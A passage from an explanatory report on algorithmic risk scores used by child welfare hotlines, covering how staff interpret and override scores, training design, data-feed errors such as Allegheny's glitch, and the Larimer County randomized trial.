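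Workers experimented with the tool. They bet on scores before running them, and they compared the scores they got with and without a particular relative included. One screener told the researchers that allegations made no difference to the score, then reran an old truancy case with new allegations of neglect and substance abuse and saw the score go up. A supervisor once saw a 14 turn into a 7 with no apparent change in the inputs, and another worker compared using the tool to "religious faith".

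Their theories were better than one might expect from this, but several were only half right.

| What workers believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Many earlier reports raise the score | It did give them a positive weight |
| Younger children get higher scores | Largely true |
| Any contact with public services raises the score | Substance abuse records raised it slightly, but some other mental health records lowered it, and the model had stopped using benefit records in 2018 |
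| More people on the report means a higher score | True for parents, victims and alleged perpetrators, but the number of children had a negative weight |
| The type of allegation has little or no effect (some workers) | The model had used broad allegation categories since 2018 |

Staff can arrive at the mistaken belief about numbers of people through careful observation. The tool shows the highest score of any child named in a report, so the score may well rise when a screener adds a child. The screener could naturally conclude that the model penalises large families. The workers who thought benefit records counted made a similarly understandable mistake, since they would have been right before 2018.

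Staff used these beliefs to decide how far to trust a score. When parents in a custody fight kept reporting each other, screeners discounted the score because they assumed the number of reports had raised it. This was reasonable, since the model counts reports without accounting for why people made them. One screener attributed a high score to the father's criminal record and the mother's drug use. That might have been right, but the screener couldn't check.

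Not telling staff how the score worked also didn't stop them from shaping the inputs. One worker who thought that allegation types counted avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when entering them, in case it raised the score unfairly. The county had reason to worry about gaming, and giving staff the exact weights would make such adjustments easier. But staff can use a score sensibly without the weights, as long as they know which records count and, for the most important ones, whether they raise or lower the score. The county could address gaming by setting clear rules for whom and what to enter, and by checking a sample of entries.

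### When staff follow a score they don't believe

Allegheny's workers sometimes agreed with the tool for reasons unrelated to what they knew about it. They had attended or heard about monthly meetings where an analytics team reviewed how often staff overrode high scores, but nobody had told them what rate was acceptable. One supervisor described helping screeners with cases that had high scores but minor allegations, and said "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

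Overriding a high score also meant writing an explanation, which workers found tedious and suspected nobody read. Workers felt that the replies they did get mostly defended the score, and some had stopped sending comments. But the caseworkers who have to carry out the investigations created pressure to screen families out. One supervisor screened out a family with a score of 13 partly to spare the caseworkers, and said they had complained about cases sent to them only because of a high score. Caseworkers don't see the score, so the supervisor couldn't easily explain why they had been sent those cases.

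People weren't good judges of how much this affected them. One screener said the tool had never changed their recommendation. But while a researcher was watching, the same screener saw a high score, switched from screening out to screening in, and explained, "I have to recommend it", although the score wasn't high enough to trigger the county's mandatory rule. Agencies should therefore not put much faith in what staff say about whether they rely on the score. Counting how often staff agree with the score may measure their fear of the monthly meeting instead.

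The tool did help some people. All four supervisors and some screeners used it when they were unsure. One screener found it useful for reports of a dirty house, where they worried that their own housekeeping standards might be affecting their judgment. That is a sensible use, because the screener had identified a specific weakness in their judgment that doesn't affect the score.

Staff elsewhere have reported similar difficulties. Farley, Loper and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 people in two county agencies and then discussed the results in 11 focus groups (*A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies*). Supervisors in particular valued the tool as extra information and a source of accountability. Practitioners also described a limited understanding of the predictions and said the predictions fit poorly with both the content of reports and the requirements of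 the law. *Implementing Algorithmic Decision-Making Tools in Child Welfare Systems* (Gibbs, Loper and colleagues, 2024), a later article on two county agencies, adds that the tool's complexity, communication inside the agency and staff members' roles all affected how useful they thought the tool was.

Staff would still need training if the tool were simpler. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) draws on two years of observation at a child welfare agency and describes a simple tool that improved outcomes for families there. The agency still had to invest heavily in the conditions for using it properly.

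### Do other public servants do the same?

Selective adherence means following advice when it matches one's own view and discounting it when it doesn't. Critics of government algorithms have more often worried about automation bias, in which people follow a computer despite good evidence that it is wrong. The Douglas transcripts look much more like selective adherence. Experiments allow a cleaner test because researchers can choose what the advice says.

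*Human AI interactions in public sector decision making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in which participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. They found no automation bias. In the second experiment, with 904 people, they also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, with no significant difference between predictions from a person and those from an algorithm.

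The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and this may have made the civil servants unusually alert to the problem. If it did, the result is mildly encouraging for training, because it suggests that people can learn to resist selective adherence. But one sample taken after a national scandal can't show that a three-hour course would have the same effect.

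Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just like I thought*, tested professional judgment instead of stereotypes. They gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three short scenarios: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, officers chose between two places to intercept the fleeing suspects, and a mock AI system recommended one. Earlier interviews with officers had shown which place most would favour. In the robbery, for example, most would favour the place near the highway, because cash machine robbers usually escape in fast cars.

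| | Recommendation without a reason | Recommendation with a reason |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fits police judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Goes against police judgment | 4.73 | 4.98 |

The numbers are average trust on a scale from 1 to 7. Officers put more trust in advice that fitted their judgment (p = 0.003), and those who trusted the advice more were more likely to follow it. Adding a one-sentence reason had no statistically significant effect (p = 0.33), though a larger study might find a small effect for unwelcome advice, where the averages differ by a quarter of a point.

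In the experiment by Selten and colleagues, even unwelcome advice scored above the middle of the scale, so their conclusion that officers "only trust" advice that confirms what they already thought is overstated. It's also not obvious that the officers did anything wrong. If, in their experience, robbers head for the highway, a recommendation to wait somewhere else really is more likely to be a mistake. The scenarios had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the officers were being stubborn or sensible.

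*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) describes an experiment on predictive policing with retired police officers and members of the public. Explanations that combined text and pictures increased the officers' trust in the system but didn't improve their decisions, and no type of explanation helped people trust the system to the right degree. An agency can't assume that the list of reasons on the screen will replace training.

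Field evidence suggests that staff take some account of scores. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines a large county in the western United States where a technical fault let teams see scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Across about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, seeing the score led teams to investigate somewhat fewer low-risk reports but had no effect on higher-risk ones. The effect was strongest in the first months and then faded. Refresher training might have sustained it, but staff may also have learned that the score added little to what they already knew, in which case more training would not have restored the effect.

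### Good and bad reasons for setting a score aside

A team can ignore a score without misusing it, because the Colorado models don't use the allegation, which can be decisive. Haim and Vaithianathan point out that state law concerns conduct that has harmed a child or creates a substantial risk of imminent harm. Even a very high score can't show whether a family meets that standard, because it is computed without the facts of the report.

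Those tools leave the allegation out of every score, including the scores staff agree with. If that omission is a reason to discount a 19 that contradicts a decision to screen out, it is equally a reason not to rely much on a 2 that supports one. Douglas County's teams raised the omission only when they disagreed with the score, which suggests that they sometimes used it as an excuse.

One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the reason is about something specific to this family and whether the model lacked that information. Some of the arguments from Douglas County are stronger than others.

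One team stressed a child's injury. This was clearly a good reason to question the score, because the injury was in the report and bore directly on the child's safety, but the model did not use it. Another team thought a score was too high because the earlier allegations concerned a biological parent with whom the child didn't stay overnight. This is also a good kind of reason, provided someone checks that the parent's history contributed to the score.

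In another case, a team screened out a report that scored 19 because the concerns were "from the past" and the agency had already investigated them. This reason is weaker because the model counts past reports by period, so the score already reflects how long ago they came in. The team would have needed information that the score leaves out, such as the fact that the person responsible had left the home.

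An argument that a parent's criminal record had inflated a Douglas County score would be false. The claim about alcohol might be true or false, and the team should have left it out unless they could look it up.

In four cases, teams screened out a report because the family was already in contact with social workers or a parent had already been referred to a substance abuse counsellor. They gave this as a reason the score was wrong, but the child may well be at high risk even if a second investigation would add nothing to the first. Staff who understand this can record "high risk, already in contact with services" without inventing a flaw in the model.

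### A training course built around these mistakes

*Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2022) recommends deciding first what staff should be able to do, then how to test it, and only then what to teach. Most courses begin instead with what the trainer wants to explain. For a hotline, the goal could be that a screener who disagrees with a score can name a fact that explains the disagreement and say correctly whether it was among the model's inputs. The researchers would have screeners help set the goals, since they know which cases cause trouble.

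The course should start with a one-sentence description of the prediction target, and every trainer should use the same sentence. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes its tool as estimating the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal within two years. That wording makes clear that the outcome depends on a judge. Trainers should then explain that the score doesn't estimate the chance that today's allegation is true or that the child is in danger tonight. Some staff will object that only the agency can remove a child, so its own involvement raises the risk being predicted. One Allegheny screener made this objection, and trainers should concede that it is partly true.

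Next come the inputs. A short card that stays beside the screen is more useful than a slide, because staff need it months later. For the Douglas County tool it might read:

> **Uses:** past child welfare reports and placements, open cases, benefit records, ages and genders, how many people today's report names in each role.
>
> **Does not use:** what the caller says happened, how believable the caller is, parents' criminal records.
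>
> **Model version and date:** …

The county's training said the score used nothing from the current report. That was slightly too simple, because the model counts the people named in that report. The date is included because inputs change, as Allegheny's did.

The card should also explain each band of scores in numbers of children, such as "14 of every 100" for a score of 15 in Larimer County. Managers have to add what they want staff to do with each band, because staff can't make a yes-or-no decision from a percentage alone. For a middle score such as 12, the right instruction may be "decide based on the report, and don't treat this number as support for either choice", which would at least save teams from trying to work out what the score implies.

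Trainees then need practice, mostly on past cases where the score and an experienced team disagreed. They read the report, write down a decision and the reason for it, and only then see the score. If the score surprises them, they name the fact they think explains the difference, and the trainer shows them the actual inputs. The course should also include some cases where the score agrees with the obvious decision but leaves out something important, since staff rarely question a score that agrees with them.

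There is some evidence that practice works. *Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised online experiment in which novices made a rapid series of child maltreatment screening decisions with an AI prediction. With practice, their disagreements with the AI came to resemble those of experienced workers, and their explanations drew on details in the case descriptions that the model didn't have. Beginners can therefore learn to look for what the model lacks without years on a hotline or risk to a real family, though the experiment doesn't show that their decisions were better, because experienced workers can be wrong too.

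Marking trainees on whether the child was later removed is easy, but it would teach them to imitate the model, because removal is what the model predicts. Kawakami and colleagues raise this objection in their work on course design. It would be better to mark whether trainees were right about the model's inputs, and to have experienced screeners discuss whether the reason given justified the decision. Kawakami and colleagues also sketched an exercise in which trainees guess the score and get immediate feedback. Staff in both counties already do this as a game, and they would learn more from it if someone showed them afterwards which inputs contributed most to the score.

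Trainers can also test for selective adherence. They give two groups the same report, but show one group a score of 4 and the other a score of 17, then ask each group how much weight the score deserves and why. If only the group that dislikes its score mentions that the tool leaves out the allegation, the trainer reads both sets of answers aloud. People will probably remember this exercise better than a warning about bias. Afterwards, the trainer must tell them that at least one of the scores was made up.

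Managers should attend part of the course to explain what happens when someone disagrees with a score. Staff need to know who sees the number of overrides, whether any override rate counts as too high, and who will answer their comments. If screeners learn that the analytics team will ask questions after every month with many overrides, teaching them about the inputs won't persuade them to rely on their own judgment.

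The course ends with a quiz on what staff think the tool uses. An open question should come first, such as "List five things that raise this score", because a list of options would give away some of the answers. True-or-false questions can follow, but they have to fit the local tool, because the right answers for Douglas County would be wrong in Allegheny.

| Statement | Douglas County | Allegheny, version 2 |
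|---|---|---|
| The score predicts removal from home within two years | True | True |
| It uses what the caller reported today | False, apart from the number of people in each role | Partly: it uses the broad type of allegation |
| It uses benefit records | True | False |
| It uses parents' criminal justice records | False | Partly: it uses time in the county jail |
| A child who scores 20 will almost certainly be removed | False: about 35 percent | False: about 55 percent |

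Everyone who sees scores should take the quiz, including supervisors, because whoever explains the tool to colleagues can spread a mistake quickly. The agency should repeat the quiz after a few months and whenever the model changes. It can also use wrong answers to improve the course. If a third of Douglas County's staff still thought that criminal records counted, it might help to stop using the word "priors" for two different kinds of record.

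## Helping staff spot and correct wrong scores

A screener who knows what a tool uses can often say why a score looks wrong. The right fix depends on the kind of fault. If the software never fetched a father's jail record, correcting that record won't help. Retraining the model won't help either if it already predicts well whether a child will be removed from home, but the screener needs to know whether the child is in danger tonight.

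### Four ways a score can be wrong

A record can be wrong, for example because a clerk attached another man's jail booking to the record of a child's father. A data feed can also fail, so the model doesn't receive records even though they are right.

The model can also be wrong about a whole kind of case. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports a caseworker's complaint that families with private insurance get lower scores because they "go to private therapists", whose records the county doesn't hold.

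Finally, the score can accurately predict an outcome other than the one screeners need to assess. Another caseworker said that most foster placements follow conflict between a child and a parent, not abuse. The researchers didn't check this, but if a teenager is likely to leave home after such a conflict, a high score would correctly predict removal but give a screener little information about abuse.

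| Fault | What a list of reasons reveals | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong record | The bad fact, if it is on the list and links to its source | The office that keeps the record |
| Failed data feed | A value that contradicts the file, often "none" | The technical team |
| Model wrong about this kind of case | What the model counted, but not what it missed | The developers |
| Right prediction of the wrong thing | Nothing, because the reasons are accurate | Managers, who decide what the score is for |

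Even a fault that a list can reveal is easy to miss. The invented infant from earlier sections had four referrals, a foster placement and a predicted risk of 26.9 percent. If the feed wrongly returns zero for both facts, the contribution of referrals falls from +0.9 to −0.3, that of the placement falls from +0.8 to −0.2, and the risk drops to 3.9 percent. On the screen, the two longest bars become short ones in the other column. The line "No earlier referrals" would surprise a screener who had just read about four, but only if the screen included it and the screener looked at the reasons for a *low* score.

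### The Allegheny glitch

Allegheny County had a failed feed like this after its tool went live in August 2016. When the software looked up a family during a call, some database queries wrongly returned zero for counts and yes-or-no facts. Without screeners knowing, the model scored the family as if part of its history didn't exist. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, date the repair to February 2019, two and a half years after launch, but Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues treat the scores as correct from the end of 2017.

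Showing hotline staff wrong scores on purpose would be unethical, so the accident gave researchers a rare chance to test how staff respond to them. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied it in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, and again in a 2022 version with more careful statistics. For each report, they had both the score the screener saw and the score the county later recalculated with corrected inputs. If staff had simply followed the displayed score, they would have treated reports with the same displayed score alike, whatever the recalculated score was.

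Staff did not rely on the displayed score alone. When it was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the reports whose score should have been higher, and about 30 percent of the other reports in that range. Staff needed a supervisor's approval to screen out any report with a "mandatory screen-in" flag, an early form of the high-risk protocol. They investigated 66 percent of all flagged reports, but only 57 percent of those that the tool had flagged by mistake.

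Later events suggest staff had good reasons. In the 11-to-15 range, more than half of the investigated reports with underestimated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15 percent of the others. This is a fairly independent check, because investigators don't see the score, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

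The errors were common, though many were small. The 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* covers 10,946 reports. The displayed score was too low in 53 percent of them, too high in 24 percent and correct in 22 percent. Of the 2,849 reports that should have had a flag, 1,958 had none. Staff investigated the 1,958 without one about as often as the ones with a flag.

### How much the glitch studies prove

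The evidence that staff resisted mistaken flags is weak. The 2022 data contain only 41 such flags, and the earlier 57 percent presumably rests on about as few. Staff investigated mistakenly flagged reports less often than other flagged reports, but more often than unflagged reports with similar recalculated scores. The odds of investigation were about 2.4 times as high as for those unflagged reports (p = 0.02, which missed the researchers' threshold of 0.01). Investigations of mistakenly flagged reports also seemed less likely to lead to services, so the flags may have led staff to carry out some unnecessary investigations.

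The glitch didn't affect families at random, either. A false zero changes an input only if the true value isn't zero, so scores could fall further for families with long histories. De-Arteaga and colleagues could partly predict the size of each error from other facts about the case. Families with underestimated scores may have been at higher risk than even their recalculated scores suggested, in which case staff would have investigated them more often for reasons unrelated to the error. Some differences between the original and recalculated scores weren't errors, because people's roles in a case can change between the call and the recalculation.

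Cheng and Chouldechova partly addressed this problem by comparing reports with the same displayed score and similar allegations, ages and numbers of people. Across 14,475 reports, staff were 12 percentage points more likely to investigate when the displayed score was too low, but only about 4 points less likely when it was too high. Among reports without a flag, the effect of scores that were too high wasn't statistically significant.

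Wrongly low scores may be easier to catch because a single alarming record is enough to contradict them. To contradict a high score, a screener has to be satisfied that nothing is wrong, and may prefer to investigate anyway. But people don't always correct low errors more readily. *Sentencing guidelines and judicial discretion* (Bushway, Owens and Piehl, 2012) studied calculation errors in Maryland's recommended sentences. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and discount those that were mistakenly harsh.

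### What staff had instead of an explanation

The screen showed no reasons for the score, but staff still had the caller's account and the county database, whose records were correct, and they had time to read both. Many had also made these decisions for years without a score.

De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether that experience was essential. Cheng and Chouldechova's results suggest that it wasn't. They compared 11 senior screeners who had worked at the hotline before the tool, 16 junior screeners who started later, and 49 temporary staff. Among reports without a flag, those with underestimated scores were more likely to be investigated in all three groups, by 14, 15 and 14 percentage points respectively. But new staff didn't work alone, and a supervisor's judgment may explain some of their success.

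It isn't clear that anyone "spotted" the errors. With other facts about the report held constant, each extra point on the score went with a rise of only 0.8 percentage points in the chance that senior staff would investigate, and 1.1 percentage points for junior staff. People who give a score little weight will do well when it is wrong, even if they don't notice the error, but they will also gain little from it when it is right.

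De-Arteaga and colleagues thought a list of reasons could have helped or hurt. Staff might have seen a false zero and reported it, or they might have trusted the neat summary and stopped reading the records that contradicted it. The safest design would offer the list while preserving the time and access staff need to check it.

### Overrides and racial disparities

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues estimated how many Black and white children Allegheny would have investigated if it had let the tool decide alone, which the county doesn't do. They assumed that every child with a score of 15 or more would be investigated. Under that rule, the county would have investigated 71 percent of the Black children and 51 percent of the white children referred between August 2016 and May 2018, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff using the tool actually investigated 61.8 percent of the Black children and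 52.8 percent of the white children, a gap of 9 points.

To find out how this happened, the researchers interviewed 13 workers and watched them at their desks. Most of the workers weren't trying to reduce the gap. Nine thought the tool scored families with many public records too high, and Black families often have more of these records. In one case, a family had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times and the score was 20, but the child was already in custody. The caseworker wanted to screen the report out because an investigation would achieve nothing. Another caseworker wanted to override a low-risk label because a mother had allegedly withheld her daughter's psychiatric medicine.

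Five caseworkers said they considered race as a possible source of bias in the reports, taking account of whether people reported Black families too readily.

In April 2022, county staff told the researchers that the identification numbers in their analysis didn't reliably distinguish one child from another, and recommended a different way to exclude families with active cases. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the work on the new data, which had 35,697 child records from after the tool's launch, down from 51,750.

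| Measure | Original | Rerun |
|---|---:|---:|
| Racial gap, tool alone | 20 points | 17.9 points |
| Racial gap, staff with the tool | 9 points | 7.1 points |
| Racial gap, staff before the tool | 11.3 points | 7.8 points |
| Accuracy, tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy, staff with the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

A decision counts as accurate here if an investigated child was removed within two years or reported again within two months, or if a screened-out child was neither. The main result held after the correction, but the comparison of accuracy reversed. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that these data could not show whether the tool or the staff were more accurate. The measure was also unreliable, because the decision to investigate can itself lead to a removal.

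The 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* supports the main result with a fairer comparison, in which the tool alone selects as many reports for investigation as staff did. The gap in investigation rates between reports involving Black children and other reports would have been 15 percentage points, compared with 9 when staff made the decisions.

Studies differ on whether the tool reduced racial disparities compared with the years before it. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a gap of 9 points both before and after its launch. A 2023 draft by Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the tool, found that it had reduced disparities in investigations, opened cases and removals. The draft compared changes over time between groups, which can separate the tool's effect from wider trends if the groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. In the Larimer trial, Grimon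 and Mills also found that access to scores reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-scoring children. Staff judgment could therefore have reduced the disparities in the tool's scores while the scores reduced some of the disparities in staff decisions.

Overrides can also widen racial gaps. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that this happened in Kentucky, where judges overrode lenient bail recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. A smaller gap doesn't prove that the right children got help, so an agency needs to check individual decisions as well as overall rates.

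Staff may also struggle to make up for sparse records. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) studied a different Allegheny tool, which ranks people for housing help. It found no significant racial gap in services after launch among people assessed with the main version, but among those assessed with an alternative version, the gap was at least as large as before launch. Differences in data quality explained part of the remaining disparities.

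### How often staff overrode the flag

The county reported that staff agreed with 61 percent of its default screen-in flags between 1 December 2016 and 29 November 2018. Other researchers got different rates for roughly the same period.

| Source | What it counted | Share investigated |
|---|---|---:|
| Allegheny County Department of Human Services | Referrals with a flag | 61% |
| Cheng and Chouldechova | Referrals with a displayed flag | 63% |
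| *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020 version | Cases with a displayed flag | 66% |
| *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2022 version | Referrals that should have had a flag | 77% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Children with a flag, using recalculated scores | 79% |

Counting children instead of referrals gives large families more weight. Using recalculated scores adds reports on which staff never saw a flag, so the last two rows don't measure agreement with the screen. Each team also excluded different cases. These choices also affect the overall share of reports investigated after the launch, which the two versions of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* put at about 45 percent and 57 percent.

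An agency that publishes a concurrence rate should therefore say what it counted. Even then, the rate doesn't show whether staff overrode the right flags. A rate of 61 percent could mean that screeners caught hundreds of mistakes or that they ignored hundreds of good warnings.

### Seeing the model can make mistakes harder to notice

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether reducing the number of inputs and showing the calculation helps people catch errors, using four online experiments with 3,800 participants in total.

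In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Four groups had help from a model that used two or eight inputs and either showed or hid its weights. A fifth group had no model. All versions of the model made essentially the same predictions, so only the presentation differed. The researchers also included an unusual apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's estimate was much too high.

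People who saw the two-input model with its weights were best at working out what the model would predict, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely. People who could see the weights were also worse at correcting the model's large mistake on an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected information overload, with participants paying less attention to the apartment because they were busy with the calculation. In a later experiment, pointing out the unusual features helped people correct the error.

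These experiments are several years old, and the participants had no training in property valuation and little at stake. A screener who has spent ten minutes on a family's file might do better. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a short model's errors will be obvious.

Research on chatbots has since found a similar problem. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with an AI system's help. Explanations made people rely more on the system's answers, whether they were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the system gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

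The comparison is loose because a screener can't look up the right answer for a hotline score. But it fits the 2025 policing experiment described earlier, in which explanations raised officers' trust without improving their decisions. It also supports linking each factor to the record it came from, because a source gives people something to check.

Another option is to ask staff for their own decision before showing them the score, but according to De-Arteaga and colleagues, experiments with this approach have had mixed results. For a hotline, I would start with a warning such as "this family has four referrals in the file but the model received none". Software can generate this warning automatically, and it shows staff which input is wrong.

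### When overrides do more harm than good

Suppose a hotline produces 1,000 scores, of which 100 point to the wrong decision. Staff override half of those 100 and 20 percent of the other 900.

| | Staff follow the score | Staff override it |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 wrong scores | 50 remain wrong | 50 repaired |
| 900 right scores | 720 remain right | 180 spoiled |

Staff repaired 50 decisions and spoiled 180. The hotline now makes 230 wrong decisions instead of the 100 it would have made by following every score. To break even, staff could override no more than 50 of the 900 right scores, or 5.6 percent. In general,

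break-even rate = share of scores that are wrong × share of those that staff override ÷ share of scores that are right

In this example, the limit is 0.1 × 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 0.056, or 5.6 percent. Staff have to be more selective when the tool is more accurate. If only 20 of the 1,000 scores were wrong and staff still caught half of them, they could override only about 1 percent of the right ones before they introduced more errors than they corrected.

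This danger appeared in an experiment by Green and Chen, which Cheng and Chouldechova describe. Online participants used a risk score to make predictions about defendants awaiting trial. Their predictions were less accurate than the score's, and they couldn't judge well how accurate their own predictions or the score's were.

The same arithmetic can also justify a high override rate. Allegheny staff agreed with 61 of every 100 flags and overrode the other 39. If each override was simply right or wrong, at least 20 of the 39 had to be right for the overrides to do more good than harm. That is quite possible, since many of even the highest-scoring children never enter foster care.

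The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but some do more harm than others. If catching one missed case of serious abuse mattered as much as avoiding four unnecessary investigations, catching 50 missed cases would outweigh causing 180 unnecessary investigations. Managers need to decide how to weigh these errors before they set a target for overrides.

Requiring staff to give a specific reason for each override could reduce wrong decisions. Suppose they may override a score only if they can name a fact that the model got wrong or didn't have. They might then correct 40 wrong scores instead of 50, but wrongly override only 27 right ones instead of 180. The hotline would make 87 wrong decisions, fewer than if staff followed every score. These numbers are invented too, and an agency would have to measure its own.

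### A procedure for correcting scores

Allegheny's staff worked around the glitch one family at a time, but this didn't repair the feed. An agency needs a way for screeners to report scores they doubt, so that any underlying error can be fixed for later families.

1. Trace the factor to its record. The screener clicks on the suspicious line and checks the name, date and source. If history seems to be missing, they compare the model's inputs with the file they have just read, and search for a second identification number or another spelling of the name.

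2. Flag the fault. A short menu can offer the four types from the start of this section, plus "not sure". A wrong record goes to the office that keeps it, because a screener shouldn't rewrite a jail's records. Several reports of missing history on the same day go to the technical team as a possible failed feed. The decision about the child doesn't wait for any of this.

3. Rescore the case. The software recalculates the score with the disputed fact corrected and keeps both versions. If that isn't possible, the screen marks the score as unreliable and staff decide without it. The software also logs every rerun, so that nobody can quietly keep changing inputs until the number suits them. After a failed feed, the agency rescores every affected family and reviews the reports it screened out.

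4. Log the reason for an override. Allegheny already required this for high scores, but overrides of low scores need reasons too, or the agency will learn about only half of the tool's mistakes. An invented entry might read: "Score 19, screened out. Three of the four referrals came from the father's former partner during a custody dispute, and investigators found nothing each time. Model wrong about this kind of case."

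5. Review the logs every month. Reviewers who don't know the score should also examine a random sample of cases in which staff *followed* it, since an override log contains only the mistakes that someone noticed. With both samples, the agency can estimate how many scores staff repaired and how many they spoiled. Any family's successful challenge to a record belongs in the same review.

6. Report back to staff. The screener who flagged a fault should hear what happened to it, even if the answer is that the record was right. Everyone else should get a short list of confirmed faults and repairs. If staff stop sending comments, as some in Allegheny did, the agency loses its cheapest warning system.

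The software should look for some wrong scores without waiting for a complaint. Each day, it can compare the share of zeros for every factor with the share in the training data. In Allegheny, the glitch visibly raised that share for the worst-affected yes-or-no factors, so a simple alarm could have caught it within weeks. The software should also save the exact inputs behind every score. Neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce the glitch afterwards, so they couldn't work out how it would have affected earlier cases.

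## Testing whether explanations improve decisions

To test whether explanations improve decisions, researchers would have to show staff the score for every family and the reasons behind it for only some. Child protection agencies have allowed several trials of the scores themselves, in which staff saw the score for some families but not others. The best of these suggests that a score can protect children even when nobody explains it. No hotline appears to have published a trial of explanations, so the case for showing them there still rests mainly on screeners' reports that they find them helpful.

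### What happened in Larimer County

Grimon and Mills ran the most informative trial. For 17 months from November 2020, software in Larimer County randomly assigned each family to one of two groups the first time a report named them. Teams could see scores for only one group, and a family was meant to keep its assignment if reported again. The main analysis covers 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals. About 170 workers took part, usually in teams of four to six, and the same workers handled both groups.

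In each meeting, someone read the caller's allegation aloud, and then a worker looked up the family in the tool. For families in the control group, the screen showed no number and the note-taker wrote "No Score". For the other families, the team saw each child's score, with the highest one most prominent, and a chart of removal rates. Staff knew the model's inputs but got no explanation of individual scores.

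To measure harm, Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records. They counted each child's visits in six categories associated with maltreatment, such as injuries, preventable emergencies and exposure to drugs. They then put the six counts on a common scale and averaged them into a harm index. They started counting 30 days after the report because an investigation can itself lead to a neglected child seeing a doctor.

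Children whose teams could see scores had a harm index 0.05 standard deviations lower than the control group's (p = 0.046). They also had 21 percent fewer hospital visits for injuries (p = 0.068). Teams investigated about 30 percent of children in each group, so a higher investigation rate can't explain the differences.

The average improvement of 0.05 standard deviations is larger than it sounds, because it is about a ninth of the gap in the index between children who entered foster care during the trial and those who did not (0.46 standard deviations). The benefit seems to have gone mostly to children at the worst end of the index, as the share in the worst 1 percent fell by about 60 percent. An earlier draft put the fall in injury visits at 29 percent, based on 3,431 children, but the 21 percent figure comes from the larger sample and is the better one to use.

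### Better choices without following the score

Teams that saw scores were about as likely to investigate a child at any given score, including high ones, as teams that did not. The tool seems to have improved how teams chose among children with similar scores.

Two comparisons support this. Among children whom teams screened out, those in the score group later had a harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower than those in the control group, although the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. None of these children had just been investigated, so the difference suggests that teams had become better at recognising who was safe. Among children whom teams sent for investigation, investigators found injuries in about 11 percent of the score group and 6 percent of the control group. Investigators didn't normally see the scores, so the scores probably hadn't made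 them look harder.

Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history and let them focus more on information the model lacked, especially the new allegation. The meeting notes partly support this. With scores available, the share of notes that mentioned siblings or custody rose from 59 to 63 percent (p = 0.059), and the share with words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate" rose from 65 to 69 percent (p = 0.039). The benefit was also almost entirely in harder cases. Children in the score group did better when the notes expressed some uncertainty, as about half did, but the score made no difference otherwise.

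The word counts are only suggestive, since the researchers chose the word groups with this theory in mind. The researchers also can't rule out that seeing any number on the screen, whatever its value, would have reminded teams to think about the family's history.

If the theory is right, it isn't clear that explanations would help, because a list of contributions contains only facts the model already has. The list might reassure a team that the score has covered the four earlier referrals, so they can concentrate on the bruise. It might equally lead them to argue about the referrals again. A trial of unexplained scores can't show which would happen.

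### How secure the Larimer result is

The main p-value is close to the significance threshold, and although the researchers registered the hospital outcomes in advance, they chose how to combine them into a harm index afterward. Most of the other combinations they tried gave similar results, but counting each relevant visit only once gave a weaker result (p = 0.10). The share of children with any hospital visit, about 41 percent, hardly changed.

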